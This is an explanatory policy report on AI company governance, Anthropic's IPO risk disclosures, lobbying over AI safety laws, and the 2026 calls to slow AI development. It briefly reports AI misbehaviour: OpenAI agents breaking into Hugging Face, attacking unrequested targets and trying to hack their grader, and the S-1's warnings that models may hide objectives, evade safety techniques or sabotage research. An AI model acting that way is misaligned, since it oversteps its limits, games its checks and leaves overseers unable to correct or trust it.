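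The two attorneys general won some protection for safety. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and a safety committee can halt a release. These commitments are stronger than most companies accept. But the boards of the Foundation and the business had almost the same members when the change took effect, so the Foundation would largely have been supervising itself.

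### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million.

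Anthropic therefore added a further check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, describes how the company divides power:

- **The Trust** elects a majority of the board through a special class of shares that carries no right to profits.
- **The seven founders** hold a single share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
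- **Employees** have a class of shares that lets them vote on a few specified matters.
- **Public shareholders** have ordinary votes, but the founders can outvote all of them together.

Anthropic's governance structure would make it very hard for public investors to force the company to abandon a safety measure, but it does less to stop the founders from abandoning one. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not really an AI safety body. In February 2026, before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

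The trustees could also face the same problem as OpenAI's old board, because employees who own valuable shares could resist a decision that lowered their value. At Anthropic, those employees would have formal votes on some questions and could also leave.

### What Anthropic sold, and what it told buyers

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The initial public offering (IPO) raised $81.3 billion at first, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks then bought all the extra shares their agreement allowed, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of mostly non-voting shares. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day.

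Anthropic needs the money for computing power, on which it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company with such obligations has to grow quickly, which makes any safety measure that slows growth more expensive.

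The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 filing runs to 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600 when it went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the most unusual passages. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern.

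It also explained how AI that helps to build AI could go wrong:

1. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety.
2. If a model's goals differed from the company's, it could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models.
3. Flaws in one model could pass to its successors and compound, and might be hard to find. Carpenter (2026) quotes this warning in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*.
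4. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become worse at measuring how safe they are.
5. The company might not notice that its development had sped up sharply until afterwards.

The filing frankly describes how recursive self-improvement could go wrong, yet Mowshowitz concludes from it that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to rivals without it. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

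Anthropic had reasons neither to describe the danger bluntly in its filing nor to play it down. The State of AI, a news site, points out that being as blunt as some employees are would have given hostile lawyers and senators material to use against the company, while playing the danger down would have left its own researchers contradicting the filing in public.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before trading began, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it, yet "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

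The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in 2023, was behind the effort. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center described itself as joining a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *AISN #86* (2026) that the Center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI signed, and so did Thomas Metzinger, who had tried to write red lines into Europe's AI ethics guidelines. But the list also includes prominent accelerationists, such as Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost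 everything".

The variety of signatories shows that people dislike Anthropic for many reasons, but it doesn't show that they agree about the danger. Soares wants governments to ban superintelligence, while Verdon opposes slowing it down. Some signatories also compete with Anthropic or sell a different approach. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Hendrycks has advised it, and Thomas Wolf's company hosts open models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Center's statement in 2023, are not listed on the website.

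The charge about racing is the strongest because Anthropic's own filing supports it. The accusation that the company weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair in the case of the February revision, which it published and explained at length. Anthropic got the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, but that was a C+, so it can be the most careful company in the industry and still not be safe.

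The statement does not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, on the day it appeared (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), though the banks had probably collected most of the orders by then.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic says it is trying to start a "race to the top". A spokesperson, answering critics in general, told Nolan that the company wants to show it can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. Dario Amodei gave a similar answer in October, after Nathan Calvin of Encode asked why anyone should trust the company (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative*, 2026). On the promise to pause, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according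 to Fortune (2026).

Companies will compete on safety only if it is profitable, because rivals will not copy a policy that loses money. Anthropic's strategy therefore depends on its promises being good for investors, so critics of the strategy have to show more than that investors benefit.

Some evidence suggests that rivals follow Anthropic's lead, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did with safety frameworks. But the strategy can spread only measures that customers, employees or investors notice and value. It is much less likely to produce a $20 billion safeguard that benefits the public but not shareholders. Competition can also lead companies to weaken their safety commitments, as all three showed when they loosened their rules.

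Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks profit explains Anthropic's whole record. In February, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing because the veneer no longer served its interests, according to the institute. She could be right, but her theory is hard to disprove because it attributes both making a promise and dropping it to financial interest. Evidence that Anthropic had kept to a principle that was clearly losing it money would count against the theory.

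### Has Anthropic accepted real costs?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best candidate for a safety commitment that worked against investors. The military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

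Competitors accepted fewer restrictions and got deals with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web, so Anthropic could have avoided the dispute with the government. A commercial motive is still possible. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about what Anthropic earned each day by the third quarter, and refusing may have pleased employees and customers who dislike autonomous weapons. But nobody at Anthropic could have known in February how far the government would go, so a company that cared only about money would probably have settled.

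The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money for some principles. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so to prevent a catastrophe, because surveillance and weapons are ways a customer uses AI. Refusing a customer does not require the company to slow its own research.

From April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which meant giving up general sales of its best model for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

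Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, and the timing was convenient. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share filing on 1 June and announced it the same day (Anthropic, 2026). But the danger had some basis. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Safety and commercial motives would have led to the same decision, so the episode gives little evidence of which mattered more.

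Anthropic's founders have also promised to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would keep about $28 billion between them. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of what they do, but founders who mean to spend the money on good causes still have a reason to want the share price to rise.

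### When a false safety claim breaks the law

A company can break securities law by misleading investors about a voluntary commitment. The statement must be false or misleading, and it must be "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In most fraud cases, the company must also have known it was misleading people or been reckless about it. The standard is stricter for a public share offering, where buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving intent to deceive.

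The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws in the United States, has brought several cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely said that it used machine learning on clients' data to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with most orders. That April the SEC and prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI made purchases that workers were making by hand.

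These cases were about whether the AI did what the company said, and not about safety. The same reasoning would apply to safety claims, though, and it would catch some of them much more easily than others:

| What a company tells investors | Could it be illegal if untrue? |
|---|---|
| "We put safety first" | Probably not, because it is too vague for a court to call false |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Yes, if executives do not believe it or leave out facts that undermine it |
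| "Outside experts tested this model before release" | Yes, if it matters to investors, because anyone with the records can check it |
| "Our models might one day evade our monitoring" | Yes, if they already have in some important way and the company presents it as only a possibility |

Like California's SB 53, securities law rewards vagueness. It also lets a company change its policies. If Anthropic truthfully told investors in 2025 that its policy was to pause and in 2026 that it no longer was, it did not mislead anyone.

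Securities law protects people who buy shares from being deceived, so a company can lawfully sell shares in a technology that might kill everyone if it tells the buyers so. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. That would inform the public, but people could not opt out of the risks it described, whereas investors can decline to buy the shares.

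## Are the companies' warnings marketing or a bid for favourable rules?

Warning about their own products could benefit AI companies in two ways. A warning that a product could end the world might impress customers and investors by implying that the product is powerful. Or it might persuade governments to pass rules that hurt competitors. Critics often make both charges at once, but evidence for one does not support the other.

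### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its technology but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word to an argument by the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow argues that Meta persuades investors it is astonishingly good at making people buy things, and that critics who warn that Meta has built a mind-control ray are repeating that sales pitch.

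Vinsel was complaining about critics, who may have nothing to sell, but others accuse the industry itself. Vice, introducing an interview with Vinsel, suggested that claims that a technology could ruin us all are "what people tell you when they're selling something". Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both take all-powerful AI for granted. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company in 2023 that the biggest risk was the corporations that control AI, not conscious machines. In her view, talk of rogue machines helps those corporations even when the speaker is sincere.

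### Do the warnings work as advertising?

The warnings began before the companies had anything to sell, which suggests they did not start as advertising. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for this century in a 2011 interview, when the company was a year old and had no product. Sam Altman published his remark about AI as the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded and five years before it sold access to a model.

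Altman also raised the subject privately, in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that was later released in a lawsuit. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. But Musk was very rich and feared AI, and Altman wanted his help. These statements came too early to be advertising to customers, but they could still have been an appeal to donors and recruits.

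The marketing charge fits some episodes better than others. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it. The decision made a modest research model famous. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Caution may still have been sensible, since nobody knew beforehand how people would use the model, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than OpenAI had warned.

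Some warnings also make poor advertisements. Anthropic has said both that a model can find thousands of software flaws and that it might hide its objectives. A desire for sales explains the first statement, which suggests that the model is skilled, but not the second, which suggests to a customer such as a bank that the model shouldn't be trusted with its accounts.

Events since 2019 have given the companies' warnings more support. Mythos's hacking ability and the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face were both real. Criminals have also used Anthropic's Claude for fraud and attempts to write malware, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data, according to security researchers cited by the AI Now Institute. These cases challenge any claim made in 2023 that dangerous AI was a fantasy, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. Fraud and theft are also the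 kind of present harm that Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now thinks Anthropic has neglected since its first safety policy.

The marketing theory explains reasonably well how companies publicise some warnings, but it explains poorly where the warnings came from. It also does little to explain Geoffrey Hinton's warning, because he left Google before giving it.

### How an industry can profit from being regulated

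The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why a business might want to be regulated. A government can do what companies can't do alone, such as keeping out newcomers, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. The few companies that each gain a lot from such a rule work hard to get it, while the millions of customers who each lose a little seldom notice. Stigler pointed to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new airline onto the main national routes since 1938.

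Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, made this charge in 2023. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports him saying that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Open-source developers let anyone download their models, which threatens companies that charge for access. Ng also said that lobbyists had used the fear of extinction to argue for damaging laws.

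Marc Andreessen borrowed an older analogy in an essay the same year, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought alcohol wicked, and bootleggers gained from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen cast sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

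The logic of the charge is that a costly safety rule can benefit a large developer by shutting out smaller rivals. Suppose, for example, that a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, and a start-up that can't afford it would otherwise have taken $50 million of a large developer's annual profit. The large developer gains $30 million a year from the rule. If the law exempts the start-up, the large developer still pays the $20 million and also loses the $50 million. A company trying to shut out small rivals should therefore want costly rules and oppose any exemption for small firms.

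### What the companies said and what they sought

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Called for regulation in public; told officials GPT-3 was not high-risk; signed the code of practice | Signed the code; critics say it lobbied for weaker rules | Wanted duties to fall on firms that apply AI to risky uses; signed the code with complaints | Wanted lighter rules for open models; refused to sign the code | Invested in Mistral, which fought binding rules for models |
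| **SB 1047** | Opposed it, preferring federal rules | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | Opposed it | Opposed it and campaigned publicly |
| **SB 53** | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU schemes instead | Endorsed it | Trade groups opposed it | Called it a positive step once signed | Argued that state AI laws might be unconstitutional |
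| **RAISE Act** | Welcomed the amended law | Criticised the 2025 bill, then welcomed the amended law | Trade groups opposed it | An industry alliance it co-founded opposed it | Opposed it |
| **2026 federal bills** | Its president funds a campaign for one national law | Circulated its own draft; now says federal rules should be a floor | Its trade association wants one national law | Its trade association wants one national law | Its founders fund a campaign for one national law |

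The table probably makes everyone look better than they should, because most lobbying never becomes public. OpenAI's position on the EU law became public only because TIME obtained a paper that the company had sent to officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Eight months later, Altman asked the Senate to require licences for powerful models. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think GPT-3 is harmless and its successors are dangerous. But a company trying to use the EU law to burden its rivals would have asked for stricter rules.

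SB 1047 is the hardest case for Stigler's theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta could most easily have afforded its audits, yet all three opposed it. Anthropic, which had about 500 employees at the time, gave it lukewarm support. Industry groups also opposed the June 2026 federal draft, as did civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner.

Companies have been friendlier to mild laws, especially a mild national law that would replace stricter state ones. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes a single national framework as the central demand of the industry's super PACs. AINews reported that lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz have also argued that state AI bills could unlawfully restrict commerce between states. Pushing for a mild national law is also an attempt to get favourable rules, but such a law would help both large and small developers,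 and the losers would be people who wanted more protection.

AI companies have begun to disagree about outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois audit law before the legislature passed it in May 2026, and Governor Pritzker has since signed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it. If audits reliably kept out competitors, Google should want more of them.

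### Did Anthropic weaken safety bills?

Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of almost the opposite of what Sacks alleges. The Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A post summarised in the forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the same accusation about the EU's rules, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

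The record on SB 1047 supports part of the charge. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state regulator and concentrate on punishing companies that had actually caused a catastrophe. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) overstates the company's position by saying it publicly opposed the bill. After the legislature amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (THE Journal, *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

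The draft federal bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026 did more damage to Anthropic's reputation. The company had given it to several congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. They need no licence, and the developers may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
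2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. To block a model, the department must persuade a federal court that the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
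4. The court gives no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. It must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it said regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changes.

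Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He still concludes that Anthropic's business interests won. If so, they were not the interests Stigler described, because cheap audits by unlicensed evaluators would keep nobody out of the market. Hashim's own explanation is that Anthropic wanted protection from a capricious government that had recently punished it.

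Anthony Cimino, who runs federal affairs at Anthropic, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that Anthropic would narrow the language on state laws. Mowshowitz thought this missed the point, because a model that might cause irreversible harm has to be taken down before the case is argued in court.

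Amodei gave a much fuller reply on 7 December, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 printed a complete translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He says he judged in 2024 that all the large AI companies loathed SB 1047, and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He spent several hours a day for weeks on the bill, writing alternative versions, trying to soften the industry's opposition and phoning the governor to repeat Anthropic's support. He says one investor made mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright. Amodei also blames safety advocates for pushing a bill so strong that it helped unite their opponents for years.

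He says Anthropic had drafted stronger text for SB 53, which the bill's author had to weaken to get another large company to stay neutral. He takes responsibility for two mistakes with the leaked text, packaging it as a complete bill and overriding too much state law. He says he had not read it because it was a quick attempt to put existing proposals into legal language after congressional offices asked for this.

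Newsom's veto of SB 1047 only partly supports Amodei's account, because he vetoed the version that Anthropic had helped to soften. Anthropic's work in the states is better evidence for it. The company is pressing states for tougher laws than those of 2025, and its head of state policy told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. The excuse about the leaked draft is weaker, because Cimino's team had shown the draft to lawmakers, and a chief executive who read every line of a state bill might be expected to look at a federal one.

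Amodei now promises to support mandatory audits, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and rules that can block a release. Congress will soon be able to check whether he keeps that promise.

### Do size thresholds protect small firms?

The laws that have passed mostly exempt small developers, and Anthropic says it wanted that. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it treats small and large companies differently, and that Anthropic did not even want to be "accused of stifling competition". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the bill also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. Anthropic would probably not have endorsed a bill that offered newcomers cheap computing if it wanted to shut them out.

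Sacks has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could still burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His argument has merit for companies near a revenue threshold. Suppose crossing a $500 million threshold adds $20 million a year in costs. A company that makes ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales would need another $200 million in annual sales to recover them. SB 53's duties probably cost far less, since they mostly involve writing and publishing documents. The FRONTIER Act's staged duties would make the increase in costs less abrupt.

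A threshold based only on computing power would cover more developers as computing got cheaper, even if lawmakers didn't intend it to. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price halved every two years, the same training run would cost $12.5 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. That is a good reason to add a test based on revenue or spending, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do for their heavier duties. But under a revenue test, a well-funded developer with little revenue could train a very dangerous model and escape most of SB 53. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product.

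Companies that oppose a bill also use its effect on small firms as an argument against it. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the RAISE Act's fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, replied that he had written it to exclude them.

These exemptions do not resolve Ng's worry about open models. Thousands of small businesses build on models that larger companies give away. If a law makes a large developer liable for what strangers do with a published model, the developer may stop publishing, and the small businesses would lose the models they build on even if no regulator ever contacted them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would gain. This is the most plausible way safety rules could protect an incumbent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do little to bring it about, because neither forbids publishing a model.

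### Whom should a legislator believe?

AI companies can benefit from warning about the risks of AI, and their warnings may still be true. A sensible response is to have independent experts assess the risks and not to let the companies write the rules that govern them.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A company that profits from warning about it would do so 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. The company's warning should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 11%. If an independent scientist would give the same warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, the scientist's warning should raise the estimate from 10% to 40%. A self-interested warning like the company's is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives the legislator no reason to lower the estimate.

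Companies' reassurances about AI risk should be discounted for self-interest as much as their warnings are. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in companies that would grow faster without safety rules, and Meta had an open model to defend when it fought SB 1047. A legislator who ignores Amodei because he runs Anthropic should ignore Andreessen too, and rely on people and records that neither of them pays for. If those aren't available, the most useful statements from companies are those that go against their own interests, such as an admission that they might not notice their models deceiving them.

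A company that is right about a danger still has no special claim to choose the remedy. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, complains in Newsweek that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. By Amodei's account, congressional offices asked Anthropic for the text, which supports at least the first part of Massie's complaint.

Even so, a legislator can't just do the opposite of what a company recommends. Amodei argues that a government agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax, because nobody makes it justify its decisions, while one that has to convince a court will be more rigorous. He admits that this sounds like a company protecting itself and asks people to judge the argument on its merits. The history of chemicals regulation suggests he is half right. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent about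 ten years building its case against asbestos before it banned most uses in 1989. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown it had chosen the least burdensome rule. The agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under that power until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

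## Did the companies slow down after calling for it in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. By early December, Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices, OpenAI had agreed to a more limited arrangement, and both companies had released new models. Outsiders still could not tell whether either company was developing AI more slowly.

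### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei started the September calls for a slowdown with an essay, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm. The essay's title echoed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, then tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

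He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
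3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be among the hardest.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

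Pacing did not mean halting, however, and Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast". He gave no rate in his three steps. If a company doubled its pace over a year and then cut it by a quarter, it would have slowed down but would still be moving 1.5 times as fast as before the doubling.

### What the others endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

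Only Altman added a commitment that an outsider could check. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed an essay without saying which parts they would carry out, so it would be hard to show that either had broken his word.

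David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the call had been "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. A company's refusal to slow down alone proves little, because in the two-company game described earlier, even a company that sincerely wants everyone to pause does worse by pausing alone. But a company can admit evaluators even if its rivals don't, and refusing to do so would have supported Sacks's accusation.

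In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position has a commercial reason to favor a limit on the pace of AI development, because a limit that everyone obeys makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

### How much slowing would China allow?

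Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this, writing that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep a steady pace. If the Americans work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so the lead lasts 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it lasts 32 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months if the leader works at a fraction *s* of full speed.

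The American lead would last longer if Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too. It would be shorter if they were speeding up. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt, but it does not rule out a moderate slowdown of a year or two.

### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei's second step is legally awkward because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. ABC News reported that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

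On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Under American law, similar behavior by rivals does not by itself prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need evidence beyond the four similar statements. They may also struggle to show that they were harmed if the companies kept releasing better models.

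Altman was right about what a company can do by itself. OpenAI needs nobody's permission to hire evaluators or hold back a dangerous model. Amodei's request was about limits that companies would set together, and good intentions might not make those lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

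In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which kinds of cooperation the government was likely to challenge, but it would not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'. A company has most reason to keep a promise to slow down if its rivals do the same, but that kind of promise is also the most likely to provoke such a lawsuit.

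### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees got equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

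The new terms were better than those for METR's earlier assessment of an Anthropic document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did not ask for redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement.

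METR's first large assessment appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, starting a month before Amodei made his promise. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on models' test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

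METR relied mainly on an index that combines many capability tests into one score. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
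| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

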